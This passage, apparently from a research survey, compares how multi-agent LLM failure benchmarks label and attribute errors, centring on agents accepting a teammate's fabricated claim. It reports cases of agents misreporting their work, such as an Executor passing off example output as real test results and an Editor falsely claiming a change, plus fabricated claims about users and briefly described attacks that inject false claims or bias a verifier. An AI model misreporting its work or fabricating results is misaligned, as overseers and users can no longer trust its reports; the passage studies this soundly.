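The taxonomy in *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead locates failures inside the agent. Ma and colleagues list its headings as memory, reflection, planning, action and system-level operations. Pitre and colleagues add that it draws on three kinds of task, allows several faults per trace and does not focus on communication between agents. The division is useful for repairing an agent, because one that forgets needs a different fix from one that plans badly.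 But the first four headings are all parts of a single agent, so a false message from a teammate has no obvious place among them.

### Labels for inventing and for accepting

The table shows whether each scheme has a label for invented information and one for accepting it from another agent.

| Study | Traces | Several agents? | Label for invented information | Label for accepting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
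| Pitre and colleagues | 3,211 failed runs, mostly debates | Yes | Yes, two: guessing, and weak or fabricated evidence | Partly, mixed with other faults |
| Deshpande and colleagues | 148 runs on GAIA and SWE-bench | About four in five | Yes, two: language-only and tool-related hallucination | No |
| Barke and colleagues | 170 failed runs | 131 of them | Yes, mixed with omissions | No, only for misreading a teammate's output |
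| Ma and colleagues | 307 failed workflow runs | Yes, linked as nodes | None among the node types | None among the node types |
| Zhu and colleagues | Runs on three kinds of task | Headings describe one agent | None among the five headings | None among the five headings |

The label closest to acceptance is Pitre and colleagues' "ignored or weakly challenged evidence/reasoning", which occurs in 156 of the 3,211 failed runs (4.9%). It covers agents that accept weak or unsupported reasoning without enough scrutiny, but also agents that fail to make good use of strong evidence, so the 4.9% includes both failures.

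Premature consensus is much more common and also involves agents that follow others without checking. But the label doesn't distinguish between a majority answer that is unsupported and one that is wrong despite resting on a reasonable reading of real evidence.

The *AgentRx* category for misread output explicitly includes output handed over by another agent, but the annotators' checklist excludes most cases in which an agent accepts a teammate's unsupported claim. The checklist requires the agent's reasoning to contradict the output, omit a crucial part of it or contain a clear error. An agent that reads a made-up report correctly and acts on it meets none of these criteria.

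The checklist for invented information is also unclear about how to count relayed claims. It covers claims that are absent from the user's text, the context provided and the tool outputs, but it doesn't specify whether that context includes a teammate's message.

Acceptance of a teammate's unsupported claim is even harder to see when each run gets only one label. Ma and colleagues choose the earliest action whose correction would have saved the run. If one agent invents a result and another fails to catch it, correcting either mistake would save the run, but they always choose the invention because it came first. This is a sensible way to find where a failure began, but it will almost never identify the failure to catch someone else's error as the root cause.

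### Why the percentages can't be pooled

Each of these studies has too few traces of some kind of team, so combining them would be useful, but it can mislead. For example, their figures for invented information are similar but measure different things. In the debates, the two labels for guessing and for weak or fabricated evidence make up 9.7% of all marks, while in *AgentRx*, invented information is the critical failure in 10% of runs. The figures therefore don't independently confirm that about a tenth of the problem is invention.

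The 9.7% and the 10% in *AgentRx* measure different things, so their agreement is a coincidence. The 9.7% is a share of marks, and a failed debate has 4.7 marks on average. Counted by trace, guessing occurs in 24% of the failed debates, and weak or fabricated evidence in 18%. The 10% leaves out inventions that the team recovered from and those that came after the run could no longer succeed.

Even within one set of traces, the distribution of failures can depend on whether we count every failure or only one critical failure per run. Annotators marked 402 failures in the three systems for which Barke and colleagues give totals. Magentic-One accounts for 295 of them, or 73%, because its runs are long and its agents repeat mistakes. In one run, annotators marked 22 failures, many of them for again failing to find information for the right date. A pooled distribution of all failures would therefore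 mostly describe Magentic-One. Its share falls to 35% if we count only one critical failure per run.

The studies also select different runs. Pitre and colleagues keep only failed runs with more than one round, while *TRAIL* includes a few traces with no errors. The models behind the agents range from one with 3 billion parameters to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the tasks range from ethical judgments to software repair. If one study finds more invention than another, the cause could be any of these differences or a broader definition of invention.

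Combining the collections would also count some traces twice. Of the 170 runs in *AgentRx*, 54 come from Who&When and 35 from MAST, so over half had already appeared in an earlier collection.

Applying one scheme to everybody's traces would solve the problem of differing units and definitions, but not the other problems. Barke and colleagues did some of this by running their automatic diagnosis on 1,022 traces from MAST. The most common critical failure was not following instructions or the plan, and 7.6% of the traces received a label with no counterpart in MAST. However, the diagnosis isn't reliable enough to support many firm conclusions. On the 45 human-labelled traces from MAST and Who&When, its category was correct at most 59% of the time.

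## How one accepted false result is labelled, and who is blamed

When an agent accepts a teammate's unsupported claim, an annotator usually has to record it as a different kind of failure. For example, a trace in the appendix to the MAST paper shows HyperAgent, a team with a Planner, a Navigator, an Editor and an Executor, trying to fix a bug in matplotlib, a charting library. The bug, number 25433, blocks input to a chart's controls, such as its sliders.

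The Executor's job is to run code and tests. According to Cemri and colleagues, it writes, "The above output is just an example." The Planner replies, "Thank you for running the test and providing the results", and assumes the tests passed.

Cemri and colleagues use the trace to illustrate two failure modes, breaking a role (1.2) and withholding information (2.4). Both seem to concern the Navigator, which produced a possible fix without being asked and then didn't report it to the Planner. Neither mode describes what happened between the Executor and the Planner, because a Planner that wrongly treats a test as having run is still performing its role and isn't withholding information.

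The log printed with the example covers only the Navigator's part, and the appendix doesn't give the run's outcome, so we can't conclude that the misunderstanding made the team fail.

Where the Executor wrote its caveat also matters. HyperAgent's logs separate an agent's inner notes from the messages it sends to the Planner, and information in the notes may not reach the Planner. In another run in the appendix, on a bug in the code checker pylint, the Navigator's notes contain a proposed repair, but its message to the Planner contains only the location of the code and some snippets. If the words "just an example" were only in the Executor's notes, the Planner received what looked like real test output and accepted it. If they were in the message, the Executor never claimed to have run a test, and the Planner misread the message and was the first agent to claim that the tests had passed.

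The Planner's thanks don't settle the question, because the model may simply open its messages this way. In the pylint run, the Planner also begins a reply with "Thank you for the information".

### From the claim to the failure

If the caveat was lost and the patch was bad, there are seven links between the made-up output and the failed run. An annotator could mark a fault at most of them. The table matches each link to MAST's definitions.

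| Link | What happens | Modes that could apply |
|---|---|---|
| The claim arises | The Executor writes test output without running a test | 1.2, if running tests is its role; 3.2, because a check is missing |
| It is sent | The Executor sends the output as a result | 2.6, if its own notes say that no test ran |
| It loses its caveat | "Just an example" drops out | 2.4, if the Executor left it out; 1.4, if the framework cut it |
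| It is received | The Planner reads the message | 2.5, if the caveat is still there and the Planner disregards it |
| It could be checked | The Planner could ask for the log or a new run | 2.2, if the message was unclear; 3.2, if the annotator expected a check |
| It is acted on | The Planner treats the tests as passed and moves on | None |
| It passes the final check | The team submits the patch | 3.1, 3.2 or 3.3 |

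Cemri and colleagues apply the label 2.6 (reasoning-action mismatch) to the Navigator in the pylint run, which is a precedent for using it when an agent's message differs from its notes.

Accepting the false result is the only step in the chain without its own failure mode. A Planner might read a clear, complete but false message, believe it, and act sensibly on it. It had no obvious reason to ask for clarification (2.2), it didn't ignore its teammate (2.5), and its actions match its reasoning (2.6). That leaves the missing check (3.2), which can apply even when no teammate has claimed anything.

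MAST does have a label for the opposite mistake, disregarding a teammate's correct answer. In another appendix example, an agent calculates that a painter needs 14 more hours to finish a job. A second agent gives the right answer, 49. The first agent reviews that solution, works out 49 for itself, and then submits 14. Cemri and colleagues mark this as ignoring another agent's input (2.5) and incorrect verification (3.3).

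An agent can also catch a teammate's false claim before it does any harm. In a HyperAgent run on a bug in Flask, a library for building websites, the Editor falsely reported that it had changed a method. The Executor ran a test script, which failed, and worked out that the change was missing. Cemri and colleagues use this trace to illustrate premature termination (3.1). MAST has no separate label for the Editor's false report or for the test that exposed it, so a count of MAST labels can't distinguish the false claims that teams catch from those they accept.

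One annotator could reasonably label the matplotlib chain with 1.2, 2.4, 2.6, 3.2 and 3.3, and another with only 3.2. Even the longer list wouldn't be enough to reconstruct what happened, because MAST's labels apply to the whole trace.

### Rules for assigning blame

Failure attribution seems more promising, because it names an agent and a step. The difficulty is that several agents can each have been able to prevent a failure, and the benchmarks use different rules to choose among them. A simplified run makes the differences easier to see:

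1. A user asks how long a program takes to process a file, and the Planner takes on the task.
2. The Planner asks the Executor to time the program.
3. The Executor doesn't run the program and replies, "4 seconds".
4. The Planner accepts the figure and passes it to the Publisher.
5. The Publisher submits it to the user. The right answer was 9 seconds.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the Who&When benchmark and what we can call the earliest-rescue rule. They look for mistakes whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and blame the earliest one. Let $\Omega(\tau)$ be 1 if a run $\tau$ succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let $R_t(\tau)$ be the same run with a correct action in place of the mistake at step $t$. The step to blame is then

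$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \Omega(\tau) = 0 \ \text{ and } \ \Omega(R_t(\tau)) = 1\,\}$$

In the timing example, the run would have succeeded if the Executor had timed the program at step 3, if the Planner had insisted on a log at step 4, or if the Publisher had sent the figure back at step 5. All three steps meet the condition in the formula, provided that an annotator regards them as mistakes. The formula then picks the earliest, step 3, and excludes the later acceptance, as does the similar rule that Ma and colleagues use.

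This verdict assumes, among other things, that the Executor could have done better. In a HyperAgent run on a bug in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the Executor couldn't run the user's example because another library wasn't installed. If the program in our example couldn't be run either, the honest reply at step 3 was "I couldn't run it", and the team might still have failed.

Another assumption concerns what happens after the correction. In the definition used for Who&When, the later actions are adjusted "to ensure correctness". Read literally, this comes close to blaming the first mistake of any kind, because a run with no mistakes after that point will nearly always succeed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, use the same rule but have the agents carry on by themselves after the correction, which is more realistic. (Their printed formula swaps the values for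 success and failure, but the text and the algorithm make the meaning clear.)

*AgenTracer* also automates the search. A language model given the right answer goes through a failed run from the beginning, proposes a small correction at each step and has the agents continue from there. It stops at the first correction that leads to success. The search tests every step, including those where nobody made a mistake. If it had changed the Planner's request at step 2 to "time the program and attach the log", the Executor might have run the program, and the search would then have attributed the failure to the Planner, even though the original request was good.

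The same project creates more examples by corrupting one step of a successful run. If the run then fails, the corrupted step is by definition the correct label. The label never points to a teammate who missed the planted error, even if that teammate had several chances to catch it.

### The point of no return

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different rule for their benchmark, TraceElephant. They blame the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. If $\tau_{\le t}$ is the run up to and including step $t$, and $\mathcal{C}(\tau_{\le t})$ is the set of feasible ways in which it could continue, then

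$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \Omega(\tau_{\le t} \oplus \tau') = 0 \ \text{ for every } \ \tau' \in \mathcal{C}(\tau_{\le t})\,\}$$

where $\oplus$ joins the two parts of the run. In their own example, an agent hallucinates a fact and a verifier that should catch it doesn't. The verifier gets the blame, because the team could have recovered until then.

In the timing example, failure isn't inevitable after step 3, because the Planner can still ask for a log. Strictly speaking, it isn't inevitable after step 4 either, because the Publisher could question the figure. Under a literal reading of the formula, the Publisher is therefore at fault at step 5, even if its only job is to send messages.

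Chen and colleagues avoid this result by taking roles into account. They excuse an earlier mistake only if a later agent is "explicitly responsible" for catching it. If checking is the Planner's job and not the Publisher's, the blame falls on the Planner at step 4, where it accepts the false result. If no agent has that job, the blame presumably goes back to the Executor. Who is blamed can therefore depend on a line in the Planner's instructions, even when the agents' messages are identical.

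It makes some sense to blame the agent whose job was to check the result, because we judge people in much the same way. An accountant who signs off false figures is more at fault than the courier who delivers them. But many agent teams don't explicitly assign the job of checking, so the annotator has to decide who should have done it.

### More than one answer

The third approach is to stop looking for a single culprit. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* introduces MP-Bench, in which an attribution is a set of steps with reasons:

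$$\mathcal{F}(\tau) = \{(t_1, r_1), \dots, (t_K, r_K)\}$$

Each $t_k$ is a step that someone could reasonably blame, and $r_k$ is the reason. The benchmark's three experts also describe what the agent should have done at each step they blame. The benchmark ranks the steps by how many experts blamed them.

In the timing example, all three experts would probably mark step 3, two might also mark step 4, and one might mark step 5. The acceptance would then rank second instead of going unrecorded. The note on what the Planner should have done might read "ask for the log", which is the information someone counting acceptances needs.

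| Rule | Step blamed in the example | What the verdict assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest rescue | 3, the Executor | It could have timed the program, and the later steps would have gone well |
| Point of no return, taken literally | 5, the Publisher | It could still have questioned the figure |
| Point of no return, applied by role | 4, the Planner | Checking was the Planner's job and not the Publisher's |
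| Several answers | 3 and 4, perhaps 5 | There is more than one reasonable view of how the agents should work |

The earliest-rescue rule works well in this example because the invented figure is the first mistake in the run. A false test report usually hides an earlier mistake. Suppose the Editor writes a faulty patch at step 2, the Executor makes up a passing test at step 3, and the Planner accepts it at step 4. A correct patch would have rescued the run, so the rule assigns the blame to the Editor, and the label records neither the made-up test nor its acceptance. If the matplotlib run failed because of a bad patch, it would be labelled the same way.

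When no single correction would be enough to prevent a failure, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, blame the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. They apply this to a Who&When run in which a team has to find the character missing from a program in Unlambda, an obscure programming language. At step 8 a web agent returns incomplete definitions, and at step 9 the Orchestrator passes them on without checking them. At step 12 the Assistant makes up a solution from what it has. The team answers "k", but the right answer is a backtick.

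Wang and colleagues blame the Assistant. They argue that correcting step 8 or 9 would have helped but not fully resolved the failure. This is plausible, but their method is fragile. A language model predicts how the run would have ended after each correction, and software scores how close in meaning the predicted answer is to the correct one. The correct answer here is a single character, so it's hard to see what a partly correct answer would be. In any case, the Orchestrator accepted an incomplete result without checking it, and Wang and colleagues again blame a different agent.

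### How well people agree

People find these judgments difficult even when they follow the same rule. For Who&When, three experts each labelled a third of the runs and flagged between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain. They then discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed, and checked each other's work.

TraceElephant reports how well annotators agreed on its 220 failed runs before discussing them. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like Cohen's kappa but also works for more than two annotators, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. This is decent agreement, but it is lower for the step, which we would need to tell an acceptance from the same agent's other mistakes.

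Agreement in MP-Bench was much lower. Of the steps that at least one expert blamed, all three blamed 16.2%, exactly two blamed 27.8%, and only one blamed 56.1%. These figures imply that a typical pair of experts agreed on about 31% of the steps that either had blamed.

Some of this disagreement comes from the instructions, since the experts in MP-Bench could mark as many steps as they liked and had no guidance on the right strategy. If they all had to pick the earliest decisive mistake, their labels for the timing example would agree more often, but some experts would still think the Planner was more at fault.

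### How well models do

Models have improved quickly at failure attribution, at least on short runs. In 2025, Zhang, Yin and colleagues' best results on Who&When were 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the right step. DCFA, from 2026, names the right step in 53.2% of runs by automatically generated teams, using DeepSeek-R1, but in only 24.1% of runs by a hand-built team, using GPT-5. Length probably explains much of the difference, since the automatically generated teams' runs average 8.7 steps and the hand-built team's average 51.6.

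The highest scores come from Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, who trained a small model on the dataset built for *AgenTracer*.

| Benchmark | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Best in the original paper | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, automatically generated teams | Wang and colleagues | not reported | 53.2% |
| Who&When, hand-built team | Wang and colleagues | not reported | 24.1% |
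| TraceElephant | Chen and colleagues, from the full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant | Chen and colleagues, with replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| *AgenTracer*'s dataset | Jiang and colleagues | 81.0% | 63.3% |

The last row isn't evidence of near-human performance, because software produced the labels in that dataset and a model trained on them learns to reproduce them. Without such training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified the right step in 32.7% of the same runs, which is close to the results on TraceElephant. Training on planted errors presumably makes a model better at finding where an error began, but it is unlikely to teach the model to identify which agent let the error pass.

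Chen and colleagues estimate that the failures in at least 21% of the runs in Who&When can't be attributed from the logs, because these record what each agent wrote but not the input it received. TraceElephant records both. When Chen and colleagues removed the inputs and the system descriptions, their method's accuracy fell from 30% to 17% at identifying the responsible step, and from 66% to 54% at identifying the responsible agent. In the matplotlib run, a record of the Planner's input would show whether it ever included the words "just an example".

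*Rethinking Failure Attribution* rates models more favourably, arguing that they scored poorly on earlier benchmarks mainly because those benchmarks accept only one answer. It scores models by how closely their ranking of steps matches the experts' ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top of the list. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 0.44 on runs by a hand-built team, where random guessing scores 0.13, and 0.79 on runs by automatically generated teams, where guessing scores 0.31.

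The models' answers clearly contain some real information, and partial credit is fair when experts disagree. But a ranking score can't be compared directly with the percentages in the table, so it doesn't show that the earlier results were misleading. The paper also treats variation between a model's repeated answers as a sign that the model sees the run from several perspectives, but guessing would produce variation too.

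### What this means for counting acceptances

If 100 failed runs were exactly like the timing example, all of them would be blamed on invention under the earliest-rescue rule, and all on acceptance under the point-of-no-return rule, applied by role. The agents' behavior is the same in both counts, so a percentage from an attribution benchmark depends as much on the benchmark's rule as on the agents.

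Errors by models make this worse, because an invented result and its acceptance are often next to each other in the log. A model that is off by one step blames the Planner instead of the Executor. Who&When also has a more lenient score, which accepts any prediction within a set number of steps of the labelled one. This helps a developer who wants to know where to start reading, but it can't show whether a model distinguished the invention from its acceptance, since even a tolerance of one step would count both answers as correct.

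The scores for naming the right agent don't help much either. With replay, Chen and colleagues' method names the right agent in two-thirds of runs and the right step in one-third, so it names the wrong step in about half the runs where it names the right agent. A planner typically acts many times in a run, so knowing that it was at fault isn't enough to tell whether it accepted a false report or divided up the task badly.

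One improvement would be to record every step whose correction makes the run succeed, instead of only the earliest. *AgenTracer* stops at the first success, so it doesn't test whether a check by the Planner would have worked as well. Testing the remaining steps would require more replays, but it would identify where accepting a false result affected the outcome.

Those replays would have to be repeated, because the same team can fail at a task and then succeed without any correction. Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, describe a failed run by Magentic-One in which a badly worded web search misled the team. They ran the same task four more times, and the team succeeded twice.

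If the timing example were equally unpredictable, and replays from step 1 and step 2 each had a 50% chance of succeeding by luck, there would be a 75% chance that *AgenTracer*'s search stopped before it reached the invented figure. It would then blame the Planner for step 1 or step 2 rather than for accepting the figure.

Ge and colleagues use this variation by repeating a failed task many times and treating an action as more suspicious the more closely it correlates with failure. This avoids having to work out what the correct action would have been, and it identified the action responsible for the failure in 29.35% of the Who&When runs. But it is likely to overlook the acceptance of a teammate's false claim. A planner that trusts its teammates without checking also does so in successful runs, when their claims happen to be true, so the habit doesn't stand out as a cause of failure.

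## How many failures come from accepting a teammate's unsupported claim

MAST has no failure mode for accepting a teammate's unsupported claim, and most attribution benchmarks list only one culprit per run, so an estimate has to start from related figures. The simplest approach is to add MAST's marks for related modes. Missing or incomplete verification (3.2) accounts for 8.2% of the marks and incorrect verification (3.3) for 9.1%, a total of 17.3%. Including cases where agents should have asked for clarification (2.2) brings the total to 24.1%.

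The true figure could be higher than 24.1%, because annotators can mark a run in which an agent accepts an unsupported claim under modes other than these three, or leave the acceptance unmarked, as the HyperAgent trace on matplotlib showed. For example, if a publisher stops early because a tester reported success, annotators could mark the run as premature termination (3.1).

The 17.3% isn't a floor either, because both verification modes include agents that fail to check their own work. Suppose two sets of 1,000 marks each have 173 for missing or incorrect checks, so MAST would show 17.3% for both. In the first set, 150 of the 173 are for agents that didn't check their own sums, and no acceptances are marked under other modes, so there are at most 23 acceptances. In the second, 150 of the 173 are acceptances, and another 100 acceptances are marked under other modes, for a total of 250.

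These figures are also shares of marks rather than of traces. At three marks per trace, roughly the minimum that the published counts allow, one or both of 3.2 and 3.3 would appear in 27% to 52% of traces, depending on how often they occur together. Some of those traces succeeded.

The gap in MAST is partly deliberate. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that some failures stem from limits of the models, such as hallucination, but say they concentrated on faults that better design, coordination or checking could reduce. That focus is sensible for improving frameworks. But an accepted false report involves both kinds of failure, because a model's limits produce the false report and better coordination might prevent a teammate from accepting it.

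The labels could still give a rough first count. The LLM annotator, o1, wrote a reason for each mark, so someone could search the reasons under modes 3.2 and 3.3 for checks that an agent skipped because of a teammate's report. This would take little work, but it would miss acceptances under other modes, and it would depend on how accurately o1 read the log.

### Three rates that are easy to confuse

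The share of failures that come from acceptance depends on how often agents make unsupported claims, how often teammates accept them, and how often an accepted claim decides the outcome. If we simplify by allowing one such claim per failed run, the share is

$$s = P(U) \times P(A \mid U) \times P(D \mid A)$$

where $U$ means that the run contains an unsupported claim, $A$ that a teammate accepted it, and $D$ that the run would have succeeded if the teammate hadn't.

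Suppose 40% of failed runs contain an unsupported claim. If teammates accept half of these claims and a quarter of those acceptances cause the failure, acceptance accounts for 5% of failures. If they accept 90% and half of those acceptances cause the failure, it accounts for 18%. So even an accurate measurement of how often failed runs contain unsupported claims, which is the rate researchers have measured best, isn't enough to estimate how many failures come from accepting them.

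### How often agents invent claims

The most relevant count for recent models comes from *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026). Each person in a group of 4, 8 or 16 had a separate assistant, and the assistants had to agree on one shared order or booking. In each of 25 scenarios, one person's request affected what the others could have.

In one scenario, four colleagues share a delivery order with a limit of $92. Darius has coeliac disease, and his notes ask the team not to spend the budget on certified gluten-free dishes for him, because two plain gluten-free sides will do. Only his assistant can open the notes. The other three assistants have to ask it or wait for a message, so an assistant can easily make something up about a person it doesn't represent.

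Claude Opus 5 then read the teams' logs and looked for fabrications, which Paliskara and colleagues define as claims about a person that the agent's information doesn't support. That information was the opening message from the agent's own user, the notes the agent had opened, the messages it had received and the results of its tool calls. Software checked that each quoted claim appeared in the log. Opus 5 then searched the agent's information again for anything that might support the claim, with instructions to drop the accusation if Opus 5 was uncertain.

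Teams of Opus 5 agents fabricated at least one claim in 57.6% of 2,415 episodes, and teams of Sonnet 5 agents did so in 53.3% of 2,374. These rates are high for recent models doing an everyday task. They would probably be higher if the judge had also counted invented prices or tool results.

The lower rate of fabrication before checkout is more relevant to acceptance, because each agent gets a final turn after someone places the order, and a claim made then can't change what the team bought. At least one fabrication came before checkout in 41.3% of the Opus 5 episodes and 39.1% of the Sonnet 5 episodes.

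Higher stakes didn't reliably help. Nine of the scenarios involve safety; in one, for example, a person has to eat early because of a medication schedule. In these nine scenarios, Sonnet 5's rate before checkout fell to 31.6%, but Opus 5's was 44.3%.

The main reason for caution is the judge model, whose labels Paliskara and colleagues say they didn't validate against human judgments. The same model flagged and reviewed the claims, and the Opus 5 teams it judged ran on the same kind of model. Its instructions encouraged leniency, so the true rate may well be higher, but that is a guess, and a few hundred human labels would be better evidence.

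The judge also labelled each unsupported claim as either originating with the speaker or coming from another agent, so that researchers could trace how claims spread. The published fabrication figures include only the claims that originated with the speaker, and nobody has yet used the others to answer our question. Counting them would at least show how often agents repeat what a teammate made up, although an agent can also accept a claim without repeating it.

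### Did the inventions cause the failures?

The teams in this experiment did much worse than a single agent working for everyone. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 44% of episodes, compared with 88% for a single agent, and Sonnet 5 teams did so in 37%, compared with 75%. Paliskara and colleagues state that their analysis doesn't establish a causal link between the fabrications and this gap.

If fabrications before checkout had no effect, we would expect about 41% of the failed Opus 5 episodes to contain one, the same share as in the successful episodes. A study that looked only at failures could accurately report that "41% of failures involve an invented claim", but that figure would not show whether the claims caused any of the failures.

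There is better evidence for a different problem, which is that agents often placed the order before reading the request. Someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent at the checkout, but it was in that agent's context in only 65% of the completed Opus 5 orders and 47% of the Sonnet 5 ones. Across the four models that Paliskara and colleagues tested, including two from OpenAI, teams honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time when it was in context and 19% to 36% when it wasn't.

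Agents also often changed another person's items in ways that went against the request. Opus 5 agents made 6,097 such edits, and 97% of them came before the editing agent had received any message from that person's assistant, so those edits can't have come from believing that assistant. A third assistant might have told the editor something false, so we can't rule out acceptance entirely. Still, the agents seem to have listened to each other too little at least as often as they believed each other too readily.

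These results may not generalise to ordinary agent teams. Each assistant worked for a different person, so it had less reason to trust the others than a tester and a coder on the same project would have to trust each other. Paliskara and colleagues also chose scenarios in which the users' wishes compete. So how often the assistants made things up is probably a better guide to other teams than what the experiment implies about trust.

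### How often agents go along with each other

Debates show more clearly how agents respond to teammates' claims, because each agent states an answer before and after seeing the others'. Pitre and colleagues use the label "social convergence without verification" for agents that agree because others agree. They found it in 32.8% of their 3,211 failed debates and coding runs, which is the closest thing to a published rate of acceptance in failed runs.

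The number depends partly on the labelling instructions. After marking a case as premature consensus, the model had to choose one of four subtypes, with no option for "other" or "unknown". Its instructions were to prefer social convergence whenever agreement or peer reinforcement was central, which must be true of many cases where a group agrees too early. As we saw earlier, premature consensus was about equally common in successful and failed debates on the same questions.

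Pitre and colleagues also find that, among the errors they can assign to a specific round, more occur in round 2 than in any other. Agents first read each other's answers in that round, and reasoning errors then become less common while consensus errors become more common. This shift is consistent with agents giving in to their peers, but they answer alone in round 1 and so could hardly commit a consensus error there.

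An agent's stated confidence gives its teammates little help in deciding whom to believe, particularly late in a debate. Between the first and last rounds, confidence rose by 10.5 points on a 100-point scale in debates that ended with a wrong answer and by 5.5 points in those that ended with a right one. In the final round, it averaged 89 in the wrong debates and 93 in the right ones. Agents that had just switched answers also became more confident, including in debates that ended with a wrong answer.

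Agents also often could not have checked their teammates' claims. Giving agents documents to consult cut the failure rate on two sets of multi-step questions from 74.6% to 36.4% and reduced premature consensus. Some of the agents that followed the majority without sources presumably had no better way to choose an answer.

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* appears to offer a more direct measurement. Six agents, running on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, answered 1,317 questions over five rounds. The reported rate of "false adoption" in the first round, without any defence, was between 11.7% and 18.3%.

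These figures come from three deliberate attacks. In one, a compromised agent injected false claims. In another, two agents coordinated false claims, and in the third, the experimenters biased the component that verifies claims. The rates may be useful for security, but they don't show how often an agent accepts a teammate's mistake when no one is attacking the system.

It also isn't clear that "adoption" means acceptance. The formal model gives the probability that agent $i$ adopts claim $k$ from agent $j$ as

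$$P_{ij} = \sigma(\beta_1 c_{j,k} - \beta_2 D_{ij} + \beta_3 S_{ij})$$

Here $c_{j,k}$ is the sender's confidence in the claim, $D_{ij}$ is how much the two agents disagree, $S_{ij}$ reflects their positions in the network, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The algorithm puts the sender's output into the receiver's context with a probability of this form. This determines whether an agent gets to read a message, but we want to know what the agent does after reading it.

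Some of the numbers also need explaining. The rate of "false confidence" is between 3.56 and 3.61 times the rate of false adoption in ten of the twelve rows that report both, which is strangely regular for two separate measurements of language models. Without attacks or defences, the hallucination rate is 1.8% in one table and 0.6% in another. The study counted 85,022 claims in 31,608 outputs. That is exactly four outputs for each agent and question, although the experiment had five rounds and repeated each configuration 100 times. There may be good explanations, but it would be unwise to put much weight on the adoption rates.

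The experiment by Yan and colleagues, described at the start, gives better evidence on this point because the researchers counted which testimonies the other agents endorsed, but they planted the false testimony there too.

### How often giving way changes the result

Pitre and colleagues compare the majority's answer in the first round with the team's final answer. In 3.6% of all debates, the majority was right in the first round but the final answer was wrong. Most debates didn't start with a correct majority, so the table converts the paper's figures into the rates we need.

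| Questions | First majority was right | Of these, ended wrong | First majority was wrong | Of these, ended right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA (finance) | 36.8% | 5.4% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| HotpotQA (several facts) | 41.3% | 11.7% | 58.8% | 42.4% |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 54.3% | 2.6% | 45.8% | 28.9% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 7.2% | 5.3% | 92.8% | 60.5% |
| MuSiQue (several facts) | 21.1% | 8.3% | 78.9% | 20.6% |
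| Ethics | 70.5% | 17.4% | 29.5% | 11.0% |
| Overall | 38.7% | 9.4% | 61.3% | 33.8% |

Teams that started with a correct majority lost it in about one debate in eleven, while teams that started with a wrong majority recovered in about one in three. Overall, discussion repaired many more answers than it ruined, which is a reason for caution about telling agents to ignore each other. The exception was ethics questions, which have two possible answers and little evidence to consult. On those, discussion ruined almost four times as many answers as it repaired.

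The MedQA row looks wrong. It lists only 7% of first majorities as right, yet the same teams finished with the right answer 63% of the time. Perhaps many first answers weren't logged in a usable form, or a first round without a majority was counted as wrong. If so, part of the "recovery" is an artefact that inflates the overall figure.

As Pitre and colleagues summarise it, *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) reports that debate can lower accuracy when agents abandon correct answers after reading their peers' responses. The table suggests that this happens, but that in most of these settings debates don't usually fail this way.

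We can use the same data to put a rough ceiling on the share of failures that come from accepting a teammate's unsupported claim. Of all debates, 44.2% ended wrong, and in 8.2% of those the first majority had been right. Correct minorities prevailed in 5.8% of all debates and failed to prevail in 13.5%, and these failures make up 30.5% of the debates that ended wrong. Between 31% and 39% of the wrong debates therefore began with at least one agent that had the right answer, depending on how much these groups overlap.

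In the other 61% to 69%, no agent was right at the start, so the team would still have had to find the answer even if an agent had rejected everything its teammates wrote. Giving up a correct first answer can therefore explain at most about two in five failures in these debates. On finance, general knowledge and the two sets of multi-step questions, the corresponding figures are between 24% and 44%, but on Ethics they are 75% or higher.

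The true share is probably well below this ceiling, because an agent with the right answer can stick to it and still lose to the majority or the moderator. The majority's answer may also have had reasonable evidence behind it. But the ceiling leaves out agents that found the right answer in a later round and then gave it up, and it would be too low if the log is missing many correct first answers.

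Correct minorities failed more often in larger teams. Excluding cases where the minority neither failed nor succeeded, it failed 59% of the time with three agents and 88% with seven. Some of the increase comes from being more heavily outnumbered, since a lone agent faces two opponents in a team of three and as many as six in a team of seven.

Accepting a teammate's claim might lead to further errors, plausibly because agents stop looking at evidence once they agree. After premature consensus, agents left weak evidence unchallenged in 5.4% of debates, 1.87 times as often as in comparable debates without it. They ignored a tool's result in 11.6%, 2.79 times as often.

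But the reverse order also occurred, and 70.7% of the debates in which agents ignored a tool result later reached premature consensus. Pitre and colleagues warn that none of this establishes causes. A hard question could make a team both agree too early and misuse its evidence. Their list of ten pairs doesn't include the one most relevant here, an unsupported assumption that a teammate then leaves unchallenged.

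Outside debates, the nearest figure comes from Barke and colleagues, who found that invented or altered information was the critical failure in 12% of failed multi-agent runs, with a margin of about six percentage points either way for chance. This figure comes closer than any other here to measuring what decides a run, but it concerns the agent that invented the information, and we don't know in how many of those runs a teammate could have caught it.

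### A recount that would answer the question

It should be possible to measure directly what share of failures come from accepting a teammate's unsupported claim. Annotators would have to count failed runs rather than claims, so that a run with ten accepted claims counts once. In each failed run, they would look for a claim that passes from one agent to another and meets four conditions.

| Condition | What the annotator needs to see | What it excludes |
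|---|---|---|
| The claim is unsupported | Everything the speaker had seen when it wrote the message | Honest mistakes, such as a report based on an out-of-date test file |
| It comes from a teammate | The message in which the claim first appears | An agent that misses its own error |
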